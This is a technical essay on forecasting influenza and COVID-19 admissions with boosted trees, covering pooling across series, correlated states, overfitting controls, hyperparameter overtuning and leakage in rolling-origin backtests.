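Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, explain the benefit of pooling with a standard bound from learning theory. Suppose there are $K$ independent series, each with as much information as $N$ independent observations, and errors run from 0 to 1. One forecaster picks a separate formula for each series from $H$ candidates. Another picks a single formula for all series from $J$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error on new data exceeds the training error by less than

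$$\sqrt{\frac{K\log H + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \;\text{ (separate)} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{\log J + \log(2/\delta)}{2NK}} \;\text{ (pooled)}$$

With 50 series, $N = 30$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 1,000 candidates, the limit is 0.34 for separate formulas and 0.06 for a pooled one. With a million candidates, the pooled limit rises only to 0.08. Adding more series barely lowers the limit for separate formulas, because each new series adds another formula to choose as well as more data.

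The two limits are equal when $\log J = K \log H$, so a pooled model can be as complex as all the separate models combined. If each state's record supports an autoregression with eight weights, the pooled record of 50 states supports a model with 400. Pooling can therefore make boosted trees usable, even though they are too flexible for one state's record.

The bound does not account for the fact that one formula for 50 states usually fits each state less closely than a separate formula would. For any single series, the separate model has the better guarantee if both models are chosen from the same candidates. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also call the comparison of bounds a heuristic, because a better worst case does not ensure a better forecast.

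Linear models can also benefit from pooling. On standard forecasting data sets, Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that a linear autoregression fitted to all series together was competitive with established methods fitted one series at a time, while using far fewer parameters. A study that compares pooled trees with a separate ARIMA model for each place therefore cannot separate the effect of using trees from the effect of training on more data.

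### Fifty states are not fifty samples

The bound assumes independent series, but influenza reaches most American states in the same winter, with the same strains and the same holidays. Suppose one leaf estimates the average change in admissions in the week after Christmas. If $K$ states each supply one value from last season, and any two of those values have a correlation of $\rho$, their average is as precise as one from

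$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent states. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.96. Adding more states can never raise it above $1/\rho$, which here is 2, whereas a second, unrelated winter would double it. Pooling places averages out local noise, such as a late report from one hospital, but it says little about how one winter differs from the next.

In an extreme case, *Random Forest of Epidemiological Models for Influenza Forecasting* (2022) extended the record for the 2022 FluSight challenge with FluSurv-NET admissions from 2009 to 2019. It scaled these up to a national figure, then divided that figure among the states by population, so every state received the same per-capita curve. For a model that works with rates, these 50 histories contain no more information than one.

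Correlated rows also weaken the usual protections against overfitting. A minimum of 20 rows per leaf stops a tree from isolating one odd week in one state, but not an odd week shared by 20 states. If a winter storm kept patients at home across half the country in the third week of January, the trees can learn a dip for that week and predict it every year.

Overlap in the data inflates Flusion's row count further. Its national and regional series combine state data, its two older signals cover many of the same winters, and each week appears once per forecast horizon.

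### Flusion's training-data experiments

After the 2023/24 season, Ray and colleagues refitted their main boosted-tree model with less training data, using only the figures available at the time in each week. They trained one version separately for each state, using that state's data from all three sources. They trained another on all places but only on NHSN admissions, which covered just one typical season. The table also includes Flusion's Bayesian linear autoregression, which used only NHSN data.

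| Model | Training data | Relative WIS | MAE of median | 50% interval coverage | 95% interval coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | All places, three sources | 0.625 | 46.3 | 52.9% | 94.7% |
| Boosted trees | One place at a time, three sources | 0.780 | 57.9 | 32.7% | 89.1% |
| Linear autoregression | All places, NHSN only | 0.815 | 60.0 | 48.5% | 91.7% |
| Boosted trees | All places, NHSN only | 0.857 | 63.7 | 36.1% | 83.8% |
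| Flat baseline | NHSN only | 1.000 | 67.9 | 28.2% | 88.8% |

The linear model beat the trees by about 5% in relative WIS on the short record, but the trees beat it by 23% with the borrowed history. The trees had the same features and software settings in both cases, so their improvement came from the extra data.

Dropping the older data sources hurt the forecasts more than dropping the other places. The NHSN-only version probably had more rows, with roughly 1,600 weekly observations plus those from the season in progress, compared with several hundred for a typical state fitted alone. But nearly all of its rows came from one winter. The version fitted to each place separately had fewer rows spread over many winters and did better, as the correlation between states would suggest.

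Less training data also made the prediction intervals too narrow. With full pooling, 53% of outcomes fell inside the 50% intervals, but when the trees trained on one place at a time, only 33% did. Boosted trees trained on few rows can fit each quantile closely to the past outcomes in a leaf, so the quantiles bunch together and new outcomes fall outside them. The MAE of the median also rose by a quarter, so the narrow intervals do not explain the whole loss in accuracy.

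The comparison between trees and the linear model is harder to interpret. The autoregression also shared its weights across places, so it was already pooled in one sense. It forecast recursively, had a different Christmas input and used prior distributions that pull its weights toward zero. Most importantly, Ray and colleagues did not train it on the two older sources. The experiment shows that trees need those sources to beat this linear model, but not that they would beat a linear model trained on the same data. All of these results come from a single influenza season in one country.

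### Estimating the missing years

Another FluSight team dealt with the short record by estimating what hospital admissions would have been in earlier years, rather than by giving the model several kinds of data (Meyer, Lu and colleagues, 2024, *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate Influenza hospitalizations*). They based these estimates on the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, which almost every state had reported since about 2010. These data are syndromic, meaning they record symptoms rather than laboratory results.

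They built the longer history in three steps:

1. Fit a linear regression of log hospitalization rates on transformed doctor visits, using nine states with both records and a national series.
2. Apply it to past doctor visits in every state except Florida and Puerto Rico, which lacked them.
3. Drop the seasons distorted by the start of the pandemic, move the estimated history forward by exactly 104 weeks, and join it to the real admissions from July 2021.

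A single regression for all the states generally worked better than separate or grouped ones, although it explained only about 52% of the variation in log hospitalizations. When Meyer and colleagues later compared estimates with real admissions in two new seasons, the estimates had good timing and explained about 80% of the variance, but their peaks were too low. Low peaks in the training data are a particular problem for trees that predict the level of admissions, because they lower the highest forecast the trees can make.

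The team had less than two weeks to prepare for the 2022/23 season and entered only linear models, namely ARIMA and a vector autoregression, which forecasts each state from its own past and that of the other states. It added LightGBM in 2023/24, in three versions with different training periods and tuning. The next table shows that season's errors divided by the naive baseline's RMSE.

| Horizon | ARIMA, real admissions only | ARIMA, extended history | Three LightGBM models, extended history |
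|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.97 to 1.15 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.89 | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 0.88 | 0.71 to 0.81 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.86 | 0.70 to 0.75 |

With the borrowed years of data, ARIMA went from much worse than the naive baseline to useful, and the same happened in 2022/23. The vector autoregression also improved, but by less. This makes the missing Flusion experiment more important, since a linear model can evidently gain a lot from older data.

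With the same kind of extended history, the trees' errors were 8% to 20% below ARIMA's at horizons 3 and 4. ARIMA was better at horizon 1, but that had little practical value in 2023/24 because the admissions for that week were already public when teams submitted. Meyer and colleagues' weighted average of their models was 20% worse than the naive baseline at horizon 1 and 28% better at horizon 4.

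These ratios are somewhat uncertain because the models did not all cover the same weeks and places, and RMSE gives most of the weight to the largest series, including the national total. The study also never ran LightGBM without the extended history. Meyer and colleagues argue that gradient boosting cannot be trained on less than two seasons. Flusion's NHSN-only version is a counterexample, because pooling the states gave it enough rows to beat the flat baseline, though it lost to the linear model.

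### The example of retail sales

Much of the enthusiasm for pooled trees comes from M5, a retail forecasting competition that ended in June 2020. Its Walmart data included 42,840 related series of up to 1,941 days. The winner trained LightGBM across many series, according to *SETAR-Tree*. *A Statistics and Deep Learning Hybrid Method for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2021) reports that the entries ranked first, second, fourth and fifth for accuracy used LightGBM. *A Survey of Deep Learning and Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2024) recounts that purely machine-learning entries did poorly in the previous competition, M4, two years earlier, whereas all of M5's 50 best methods used machine learning.

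*Wielding Occam's razor* (2021), a study of retail forecasting, used a single pooled LightGBM model as its machine-learning benchmark. According to the paper, pooled models are typically at least as accurate as models trained series by series, need less computation and have fewer problems with data availability.

*Local vs. Global Models for Hierarchical Forecasting* (Zhao and Abolghasemi, 2024) used the M5 data to test how widely to pool series when training a model. Each of the 3,049 products had 14 series: one for each of ten stores, one for each of three states, and one for the total. The table gives the MASE for the last 28 days.

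| Model | Total | States | Stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| LightGBM, one model per series | 1.33 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| LightGBM, one model per product | 1.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| LightGBM, one model for everything | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Pooling all the series was by far the best choice for the totals. At store level, pooling only the 14 series of the same product did best, and pooling everything was worse than fitting each series alone. A health department might see something similar if it pooled large states with small counties, or influenza with dengue. *SETAR-Tree* cites earlier advice to group similar series first and train one model per group, which is a reasonable alternative when full pooling makes forecasts worse for some places.

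The ARIMA models in this test were weak baselines, because Zhao and Abolghasemi fitted them to windows of about two months without seasonal terms. Even so, LightGBM trained separately on each series did not beat them on totals or states. Each of those series had 1,880 training rows, the same number that 36 years of weekly surveillance would supply.

### How many rows trees need

In *Machine Learning vs Statistical Methods for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2019) measured how the ranking of methods changes as a single series grows. They used 90 series from many fields, each with 1,000 observations, and trained ten methods on the first 18 observations of each. After each forecast, they added one observation and trained the methods again. Five methods were statistical, including ARIMA and exponential smoothing, which forecasts from a weighted average of past values that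 gives recent ones the most weight. The other five were machine learning methods. They included a random forest, which averages many trees, and a method that builds rules containing linear models, but they did not include boosted trees.

For forecasts one step ahead, the statistical methods were more accurate when the series had fewer than about 144 observations, but the machine-learning methods became more accurate as the series grew. For forecasts covering the next 18 steps, the machine-learning methods only matched the statistical ones, with ARIMA ranking best on average and the random forest eighth of ten. All the machine-learning methods forecast recursively, so direct forecasts might have done better.

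Cerqueira and colleagues marked 144 observations on their charts because that was the length of the longest series in an earlier study that had favoured statistical methods. They wanted to show that the earlier finding held within that range, so the figure is not a threshold. In monthly reports, 144 observations take twelve years to collect, and many disease studies have less data than that. A weekly series reaches that length in under three years, but it then covers only two or three winters.

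Simulations can show more directly what the choice between one series and many depends on, because the researcher knows the process that generated the data. Hewamalage and colleagues simulated sets of 100 series and compared LightGBM with linear autoregression, which they fitted either to the pooled series or to each series separately. The scores below are symmetric percentage errors, which divide each error by the average size of the forecast and the outcome. They can be compared only within a row.

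| True process | Points per series | Pooled LightGBM | Pooled linear | Linear, one per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, same for all series | 18 | 19.3 | 17.7 | 19.5 |
| Linear, same for all series | 180 | 21.7 | 21.1 | 21.2 |
| Linear, different for each series | 180 | 21.9 | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| Switches between linear rules at a threshold | 60 | 21.1 | 21.2 | 23.9 |
| Switches between linear rules at a threshold | 240 | 23.8 | 24.5 | 25.1 |
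| Chaotic population growth | 60 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Chaotic population growth | 600 | 46.8 | 52.5 | 52.7 |

When the true process was linear, LightGBM still did worse than the linear model with 18,000 data points, because the linear model already had the right form and only a few weights to estimate. When each series followed its own linear rule, separate models did better than both pooled ones. When the process was strongly nonlinear, LightGBM did best with 6,000 points, and by a wider margin with 60,000.

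The threshold process is the most instructive for epidemics because it resembles an outbreak that behaves differently once it reaches a certain size. With 6,000 points, most of the improvement came from pooling, which cut the linear model's error by 11%, while replacing the linear model with trees gained less than 1% more. With 24,000 points, the trees' advantage over the linear model was about 3%.

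In these simulations, pooled models usually performed about the same whether their training points came from one long series or many short ones. On the linear process, LightGBM had an error of 19.3 with either one series of 1,800 points or 100 series of 18. But the simulated series were independent, so data from real states, which are not independent, would need more rows to supply the same information.

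Epidemic data probably fall between the simulated extremes. Steady exponential growth is linear on a log scale, which suits an autoregression. Nonlinear models could gain the most during the slowdown before a peak, but peaks are also the rarest events in the training table. Each place usually has one or two a season, and neighbouring states often peak within a week or two of each other.

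## Limiting overfitting when the model is fitted

A forecaster with only one series can't pool it with others, so they have to limit overfitting through XGBoost's settings. Three years of weekly reports make about 150 rows. On a table that small, enough trees grown with the default settings can reproduce the training data almost exactly.

### Why more trees eventually hurt

Boosting fits shared patterns faster than it fits one week's noise, but it keeps fitting both. Suppose forecasts start out wrong by 20 admissions because the model has not yet learned a pattern that 50 weeks share, and each week also has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. With λ at 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each tree removes 9.8% of the shared error and 5% of the noise in a week that has a leaf to itself. A new week lands in the leaf of some old week and inherits whatever noise the trees have fitted there.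 After $K$ trees, the mean squared errors are

$$\text{training} = 400 \times 0.902^{2K} + 100 \times 0.95^{2K}$$

$$\text{test} = 400 \times 0.902^{2K} + 100 + 100\,(1-0.95^{K})^2$$

| Trees | Training RMSE | Test RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 12.9 |
| 17 | 5.4 | 12.1 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 14.1 |

The test error is lowest at 17 trees. It can't go below 10, because new weeks have their own noise. At 100 trees the training error is almost zero, yet the forecasts are only 17% worse than those at 17 trees. A wide gap between training and test error shows that a model has fitted noise, but it is a poor measure of how much accuracy the model has lost.

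Overfitting is harder to limit in real series because their noise is not independent from week to week. Suppose a hospital's only summer wave came from outbreaks in two nursing homes and lasted 12 weeks. Those weeks can share a leaf of 12 rows, and each tree then removes 9.2% of the remaining error for those weeks, almost as much as it would for a genuine pattern. The trees will then forecast another wave the next summer.

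### The Bangladesh COVID-19 study

Rahman and colleagues divided their 633 days of reports, up to the end of November 2021, into seven pairs of training and test periods for confirmed cases and five for deaths. The table breaks down the average case errors given in the introduction. Each figure is an MAE in cases per day.

| Window | ARIMA, training | ARIMA, test | XGBoost, training | XGBoost, test |
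|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 166 | 359 | 32 | 436 |
| 2 | 155 | 217 | 22 | 865 |
| 3 | 139 | 2,989 | 43 | 2,874 |
| 4 | 166 | 2,031 | 51 | 1,814 |
| 5 | 173 | 5,482 | 36 | 6,413 |
| 6 | 276 | 8,217 | 81 | 9,184 |
| 7 | 280 | 55 | 106 | 186 |
| Average | 194 | 2,764 | 53 | 3,110 |

ARIMA had the lower test error in five of the seven windows. Overfitting accounts for only part of the increase from training to test error, since even ARIMA's error grew fourteenfold.

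Error grows from training to test partly because the forecast horizon is longer. The training errors are for forecasts one day ahead, starting from real counts, while the test forecasts run through a whole period and build on earlier forecasts. The epidemic also changed course. Windows 5 and 6 account for over 70% of each model's total test error. Both models forecast too few cases on nearly every day of window 5 and too many in window 6. Rahman and colleagues point to the steep rise in cases between weeks 70 and 80 and to changes in government policy, neither of which was apparent in past counts.

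Windows 1, 2 and 7 are better evidence of overfitting, because both models had test errors below 1,000 there. ARIMA's error averaged 200 in training and 210 in testing, while XGBoost's rose from an average of 53 in training to 496 in testing.

Even that difference may have another cause. XGBoost's forecasts were too high on practically every day of windows 2 and 7, as expected from trees that predict the level of cases and fall back on levels from an earlier wave. The study used the R package forecastxgb with its trend option set to "none". The package's documentation recommends differencing instead, as "certainly better than without", and calls the default forecasts "pretty rubbish". By default, the package also chooses the number of trees by holding out random rows. When a Tuesday is held out, the training data then include the Monday and Wednesday around it, which have nearly the same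 counts, so models with many trees look more accurate than they are.

The package had already lost to ARIMA and another traditional method when its developer tested it on 1,311 tourism series (freerangestats.info, *Timeseries forecasting using extreme gradient boosting*, 2016). The Bangladesh result for cases is therefore better evidence about an untuned early package than about what boosted trees can do.

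The results for deaths point the other way, although the abstract reports that ARIMA's average errors were lower for both cases and deaths:

| Deaths, average of five windows | ARIMA | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| MAE, training | 5.5 | 1.9 |
| MAE, test | 91.9 | 79.0 |
| RMSE, test | 101.8 | 87.3 |
| MAPE, test | 235.8% | 237.0% |

XGBoost had lower MAE and RMSE than ARIMA overall, and its MAE was lower in three of the five windows. Rahman and colleagues based their conclusion on MAPE, the only measure that favoured ARIMA, by about one percentage point. That lead depends on the last window, where XGBoost was off by 15 deaths a day and ARIMA by 5. Without that window, the average MAPE would be 256% for ARIMA and 178% for XGBoost.

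XGBoost almost certainly fitted noise in the deaths data too, although it still forecast deaths better than ARIMA did. If deaths occur independently and a day's expected count is $\mu$, chance alone makes the actual count differ from $\mu$ by about $0.8\sqrt{\mu}$ on average. At 45 deaths a day, the average in Bangladesh, that difference is about 5.4, but XGBoost's fitting error was only 1.9.

### Settings for about 150 rows

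XGBoost's *Notes on Parameter Tuning* describes two ways to control overfitting: limiting the complexity of the trees directly and adding randomness to their training. No published study appears to have established good values for an epidemic series of about 150 rows. The starting values below are for squared error, and the last column shows which have a source.

| Setting | XGBoost default | LightGBM default | Starting value | Basis |
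|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 6 | No limit, but at most 31 leaves | 2 | Judgement |
| Minimum rows per leaf | 1 | 20 | 10 | Judgement |
| Learning rate | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.05 | Judgement |
| Number of trees | Depends on the interface | 100 | Up to 300, with early stopping | Judgement |
| Share of rows per tree | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | Judgement; XGBoost's documentation advises at least 0.5 |
| Share of columns per tree | 1 | 1 | 1 for up to ten features, otherwise 0.7 | Judgement |
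| λ | 1 | 0 | 1 | XGBoost's default |
| γ | 0 | 0 | 0 | Default in both libraries |

Limiting tree depth reduces overfitting by keeping more rows in each leaf. In a table of 150 rows, a six-level tree can have 64 leaves, with about two rows each. A two-level tree has at most four leaves, with about 37 rows each on average. Depth also limits how many features a single tree can combine. A two-level tree can learn that a rise matters in winter but not in summer, which is about as complicated a rule as three winters of data can support. The haemorrhagic fever study by Lv and colleagues also used shallow trees.

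XGBoost calls the **minimum leaf weight** `min_child_weight`. The average of ten rows has about a third of the noise of a single row. LightGBM's *Parameters* gives a default of 20 rows, which allows at most seven leaves here. A high minimum makes forecasts too flat near peaks. If three winters supply two peak weeks each, a leaf of ten rows has to mix those six weeks with four others.

The number of trees a model needs depends on its learning rate. With a learning rate of $\eta$ and large leaves, about $(1-\eta)^K$ of an error shared across rows remains after $K$ trees. Ten trees at a rate of 0.3 leave about 2.8% of it, and so do about 70 trees at 0.05. Lowering the rate without adding trees therefore leaves the model underfitted. With the smaller rate, stopping a few trees too late does less harm. If each tree is fitted to a random sample of rows, the smaller rate also spreads the fitting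 over more samples.

With **early stopping**, the forecaster holds back some later weeks for validation, and the library computes the error on them after every tree. Training ends when that error has not improved for a chosen number of rounds. XGBoost's main training function then returns the model from the last round rather than the best one. In the example where 17 trees were optimal, waiting 30 rounds for an improvement would return a model with 47 trees and an RMSE of 13.5 instead of 12.1. The library records the best round, but the forecaster has to select it explicitly.

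The best round is uncertain. With 30 validation weeks and independent errors, an RMSE of 12.1 has a standard error of about 1.6, which is nearly as large as the difference in RMSE between 17 trees and 100. Comparing tree counts on the same weeks cancels some of that noise, but the similarity of neighbouring weeks adds to it. It is safer to find the best round for several validation periods, take the median, and refit on all the data with that fixed number of trees. Without the refit, the final model never trains on the most recent season.

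**Row sampling.** With a row share of 0.7, each tree trains on a fresh sample of 105 of the 150 rows, so a single odd week has no influence on about three trees in ten. Row sampling is weak protection against an odd wave of 12 weeks, because almost every sample still includes about eight of them. LightGBM ignores its row-sampling fraction unless the user also sets how often to resample, so users can easily think sampling is on when it is off.

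Chen and Guestrin report that column sampling prevents overfitting even better than row sampling, but they cite user feedback rather than an experiment. Column sampling works best when the columns contain overlapping information. If each tree uses a random half of a table's ten columns, about half the trees are fitted without last week's count, and the other columns may not be able to replace it.

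If every leaf has at least ten rows, a λ of 1 shrinks leaf values by at most 9%. A λ of 10 would halve the value of a ten-row leaf and is worth trying if the forecasts still look erratic.

To choose γ, it helps to know how much a useless split gains. If the residuals are pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$ and λ is 0, a cut fixed in advance gains $\sigma^2/2$ on average, and more than $1.9\,\sigma^2$ one time in twenty. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 admissions, those gains are 50 and about 190. The software tries many cuts and keeps the best. Among 20 unrelated cuts, there is a 64% chance that at least one gains more than 190. With γ at 0, the software accepts any of these splits. A useful γ would have to be a few times $\sigma^2$, which few forecasters know well, so it is simpler to leave γ at 0 and rely on shallow trees and large leaves.

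### How a parameter search overfits

Trying many combinations of settings and keeping the one with the lowest validation error can improve on the starting values, but with 30 validation weeks, some combinations will do well by luck. Four depths, four leaf sizes, three learning rates and three values for each kind of sampling already make 432 combinations.

Suppose the starting values have a true error of 12, and 50 alternatives all have a true error of 13. Each validation score differs from the true error by about 1, at random. The starting values will score around 12, but the lowest score among the alternatives will be about 10.8 on average, so the forecaster will usually switch to something worse. Scores from the same weeks tend to be too high or too low together, which makes the problem smaller than in this example but does not remove it.

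Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, call this effect overtuning and measure it as

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{e_{\text{final}} - e_{\text{best}}}{e_{\text{first}} - e_{\text{best}}}$$

where $e_{\text{final}}$ is the true error of the chosen settings, $e_{\text{first}}$ that of the first or default settings, and $e_{\text{best}}$ the lowest true error of any settings that led the search at some point. At 0 the search lost nothing. Above 1, the forecaster would have done better to keep the defaults.

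They computed this for seven large collections of past searches, using separate test data to estimate the true errors. About 60% of searches had no overtuning, and about 10% scored above 1. These percentages exclude the 38.5% of searches in which tuning could bring almost no improvement.

In a closer analysis of 14,400 searches, the odds of any overtuning were 3.8 times as high for XGBoost as for elastic net, a linear model with a penalty on its weights. The odds were 47% lower with 5,000 rows than with 500, and 38% lower with repeated cross-validation than with a single validation set. Longer searches raised the odds, though the effect levelled off. Boosted trees were fairly robust in some of the other collections, so the figure for XGBoost may not hold generally. None of these data were epidemic series, and the smallest sets had 500 independent rows, over three times as many as a three-year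 weekly record, so the risk for such a record is probably higher.

*Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) extends the idea from software settings to decisions about preparing the data. It notes that the damage may become visible only after very many combinations have been tried, and says there is no agreed remedy. A forecaster who also tries five sets of lags and three targets has 6,480 combinations instead of 432, but often doesn't count these extra choices as tuning. With 150 rows, a sensible precaution is to compare fewer than ten settings and keep the starting values unless another setting does better in most validation periods.

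### Flusion's hundred fits

For Flusion, Ray and colleagues kept LightGBM's default settings rather than tuning them. They fitted the model 100 times for each quantile, each time on a random 70% of the seasons. The forecast for each quantile was the median of the 100 results. With 23 quantiles and 100 trees per fit, one forecast required 230,000 trees.

Fitting a model repeatedly on random parts of the data and combining the results is known as bagging. It helps because trees are unstable, and a slightly different training set can move many of their cuts. If each fit has variance $v$ and any two fits have a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $B$ fits has variance

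$$v\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{B}\right)$$

and a median behaves similarly. Suppose each fit has a standard deviation of 10 admissions. With 100 fits, the average has one of 9.5 if the correlation is 0.9, and 7.1 if it is 0.5. More fits barely help after that, so the aim is to make the fits less alike.

This is the reason to sample whole seasons. A random 70% of rows would still include most weeks of every winter, and a week left out for one state would be included for dozens of others, so all 100 fits would learn the same chance patterns. Leaving out a season removes all its rows, but each fit then has fewer winters to learn from, which raises $v$.

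Taking the median across fits does not remove the effect of one unusual winter. With ten seasons, each fit uses seven, so any given winter is in 70% of the fits, and the median will usually come from a fit that includes it. An accidental pattern that depends on two particular winters appears in only 47% of the fits, so the median is more likely to remove it. Ray and colleagues excluded the most unusual seasons, which were the 2009 influenza pandemic and the two COVID-19 seasons with hardly any influenza, but they warn that relying on ordinary seasons may hurt the model in a future pandemic.

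It isn't clear how much the bagging or the default settings contributed to Flusion's success, because none of the published experiments changed either of them. The defaults carried much less risk of overfitting for Flusion than they would for a single series, because Flusion had over 17,000 rows per horizon, enough for a tree with 31 leaves to average about 550 rows per leaf. A forecaster with three winters of data can copy the bagging, but there are only three ways to choose two winters out of three, so 100 fits would reuse the same three training sets.

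### Warning signs

A reader of a forecasting study, or a forecaster checking a model, can look for these signs of overfitting:

- The training error is below the chance variation in the counts, roughly $0.8\sqrt{\mu}$ for an MAE. No honest model can predict a count that closely.
- Over the same periods, the error of the boosted trees rises steeply from training to test while that of a linear model hardly moves.
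- The trees could have nearly as many leaves as the table has rows, and the study gives no minimum leaf size or stopping rule.
- The validation error of the chosen settings is much lower than their error on later data, or the study does not report how many settings it tried.
- The best number of trees is 20 for one validation season and 400 for the next.
- The forecast changes a lot when the forecaster drops one past season, changes the random seed, or raises last week's count by two or three admissions.

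## Testing on past data without using the future

A test on past data gives a reliable estimate of forecast error only if each forecast is based solely on information available at the time. Even a small amount of later information can make boosted trees look far more accurate than they are, and some of the ways it gets into the test are hard to spot.

### A rolling-origin test

In a fixed-origin test, the forecaster fits the model on data up to one date and scores its forecasts of what follows. This gives a single forecast per horizon, so the result depends heavily on whether the date fell before or after a peak. A rolling-origin test moves the date forward and repeats the exercise. For weekly influenza admissions, the steps are:

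1. Fix the target, horizons, baselines and score before fitting anything. One choice is admissions at horizons 0 to 3, scored by WIS, with a flat forecast and a linear autoregression as rivals.
2. Hold back at least one whole later season, and preferably several. Choose the features and settings on earlier seasons only.
3. At each forecast date in the held-back seasons, refit every model on the data that existed on that date.
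4. Forecast every horizon and score each one separately, since a model can win at four weeks and lose at one.
5. Compare the models on the same dates, places and horizons.

Using whole seasons matters in the second step because, if the cut falls in mid-January, the forecaster tunes the model on the rise of a wave and tests it on the fall of the same wave.

The schedule below uses the dates on which Delphi, the Carnegie Mellon group, scored its forecasts for 2024/25. They are 26 consecutive Wednesdays.

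| Forecast date | Latest data, week ending | Newest training row for horizon 3 has features up to | Weeks to forecast, ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Nov 2024 | 16 Nov | 19 Oct | 23 Nov, 30 Nov, 7 Dec, 14 Dec |
| 27 Nov 2024 | 23 Nov | 26 Oct | 30 Nov, 7 Dec, 14 Dec, 21 Dec |
| 4 Dec 2024 | 30 Nov | 2 Nov | 7 Dec, 14 Dec, 21 Dec, 28 Dec |
| (and so on each week) | | | |
| 14 May 2025 | 10 May | 12 Apr | 17 May, 24 May, 31 May, 7 Jun |

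When a new week of data arrives, the forecaster can add it to the training set and either keep the oldest week or drop it. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend keeping the old data when the series is short. They also note that people who use machine learning often refit only occasionally and feed new inputs to the old model in between. That saves time with large models, but refitting on a few hundred rows takes seconds.

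The baselines need the same updates as the model. In one of Hewamalage and colleagues' examples, which used a monthly series with yearly seasonality, the naive forecast had an RMSE of 37.1 when it repeated the last training value throughout and 31.2 when it received each new observation. An exponential smoothing model had an RMSE of 29.9, which is 19% lower than the naive forecast without updates but only 4% lower than the one with them.

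### How the future leaks in

The hospital series used earlier to build features (20, 26, 32, 44, 62, 74, 80 and 68 admissions) is enough to show several kinds of leakage.

Random splits are the most commonly suspected way for future data to get into training. Suppose a random split holds out the row whose outcome is 74, with lags of 62, 44 and 32, but keeps the rows on either side, whose outcomes are 62 and 80, in the training data. A tree that groups the held-out row with these two forecasts their average, 71, which is only 3 too low. A forecaster in week 5 would not yet have had the row with an outcome of 80. The best match then was the row with an outcome of 62, which gives a forecast 12 too low.

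Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured a related effect with a neural network and 1,462 days of temperatures. They compared building the overlapping windows of past values before splitting the data with building them afterwards. With ten-fold cross-validation, the careless order, windows first, lowered the RMSE by up to 20.5%, from 2.89 to 2.30 degrees. With a single split in time order, the difference was mostly under 5%. The larger figure is surprising because the folds were unshuffled blocks of about 146 days, which share windows only at their edges, so something else may have differed between the two versions.

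Centred smoothing leaks the outcome. A centred three-week mean for week 6 is (62 + 74 + 80)/3 = 72, which includes the week 7 count of 80 that the model is supposed to forecast. A linear model that also has the counts for weeks 5 and 6 can recover the answer exactly, as 3 × 72 − 62 − 74 = 80. A trailing mean avoids this leak because it uses only the counts for weeks 4 to 6 (44, 62 and 74).

Decomposing the whole series before splitting it has the same fault in a less obvious form, because the slow components bend towards values that come later. Hewamalage and colleagues tested this on a simulated random walk, where no method can truly beat the naive forecast. They split the series into fast and slow waves, forecast most of these with random forests, and scored 1,000 test steps:

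| Method | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 3.46 |
| Decomposition of the whole series, then split | 3.12 |
| Decomposition repeated on each training set | 5.65 |

Leakage made a method that was 63% worse than the naive forecast look 10% better.

Scaling each series by its overall maximum is less risky for trees trained on a single series, because it only changes the units and the trees make essentially the same splits. In pooled training, it can leak information about the future. Suppose two states each have 100 admissions in November of the test season, and later reach record peaks of 200 and 1,000. Dividing by those peaks gives November values of 0.5 and 0.1. If the trees have learned that low November values precede large rises, they will correctly forecast a bigger wave for the second state, but only because the scaling used its future peak.

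Covariates from the day a forecast is made can leak future information, just as rainfall from the month being forecast does. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses totals for the whole current day. It can't be run until midnight, so staff who start work at nine get the forecast on the day it covers. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting systems, makes the general point that such inputs make it hard to separate a model's ability from the information it received.

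Tuning a model on the test period leaks information from that period into the model through the settings the forecaster chooses. This is easy to do with XGBoost's early stopping, which stops adding trees when the error on validation data stops improving. If the forecaster supplies the test year as validation data, the number of trees is fitted to that year. The best score is then partly luck, as it is in a parameter search on validation weeks, so it no longer measures how the model would do on new data.

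When data from several places are pooled, information about the test period can also leak in from neighboring places. If a forecaster trains on Pennsylvania's latest winter and tests on Ohio's, the training data already contain roughly when that winter peaked. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) calls this indirect leakage and gives COVID-19 as an example of a shock that disturbs many series at once. The remedy is to split training and test data at the same date for every place. Large pre-trained forecasting models, such as the TimesFM model in the dengue hybrid, may also have had the test season in their original training data, which the forecaster can't fix by cleaning their own table.

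### The dispute over random cross-validation

Random splits can be valid for time series, though many forecasters assume they never are. In k-fold cross-validation, the forecaster divides the rows at random into, say, ten groups and predicts each group with a model fitted to the other nine. Every row serves for both training and testing, which helps when there are only 108. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that the method is valid for a purely autoregressive model if its errors are uncorrelated. In the paper's simulations, cross-validation estimated the true error better than a test on the end of the series.

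If the lags capture everything predictable, the rest of each outcome is noise unrelated to the noise in neighbouring rows, so fitting those rows' noise does not help predict the held-out one. In the hospital example, the later row helped because admissions had never been so high before. In a stationary series, whose behaviour does not change over time, the past would already contain many similar weeks.

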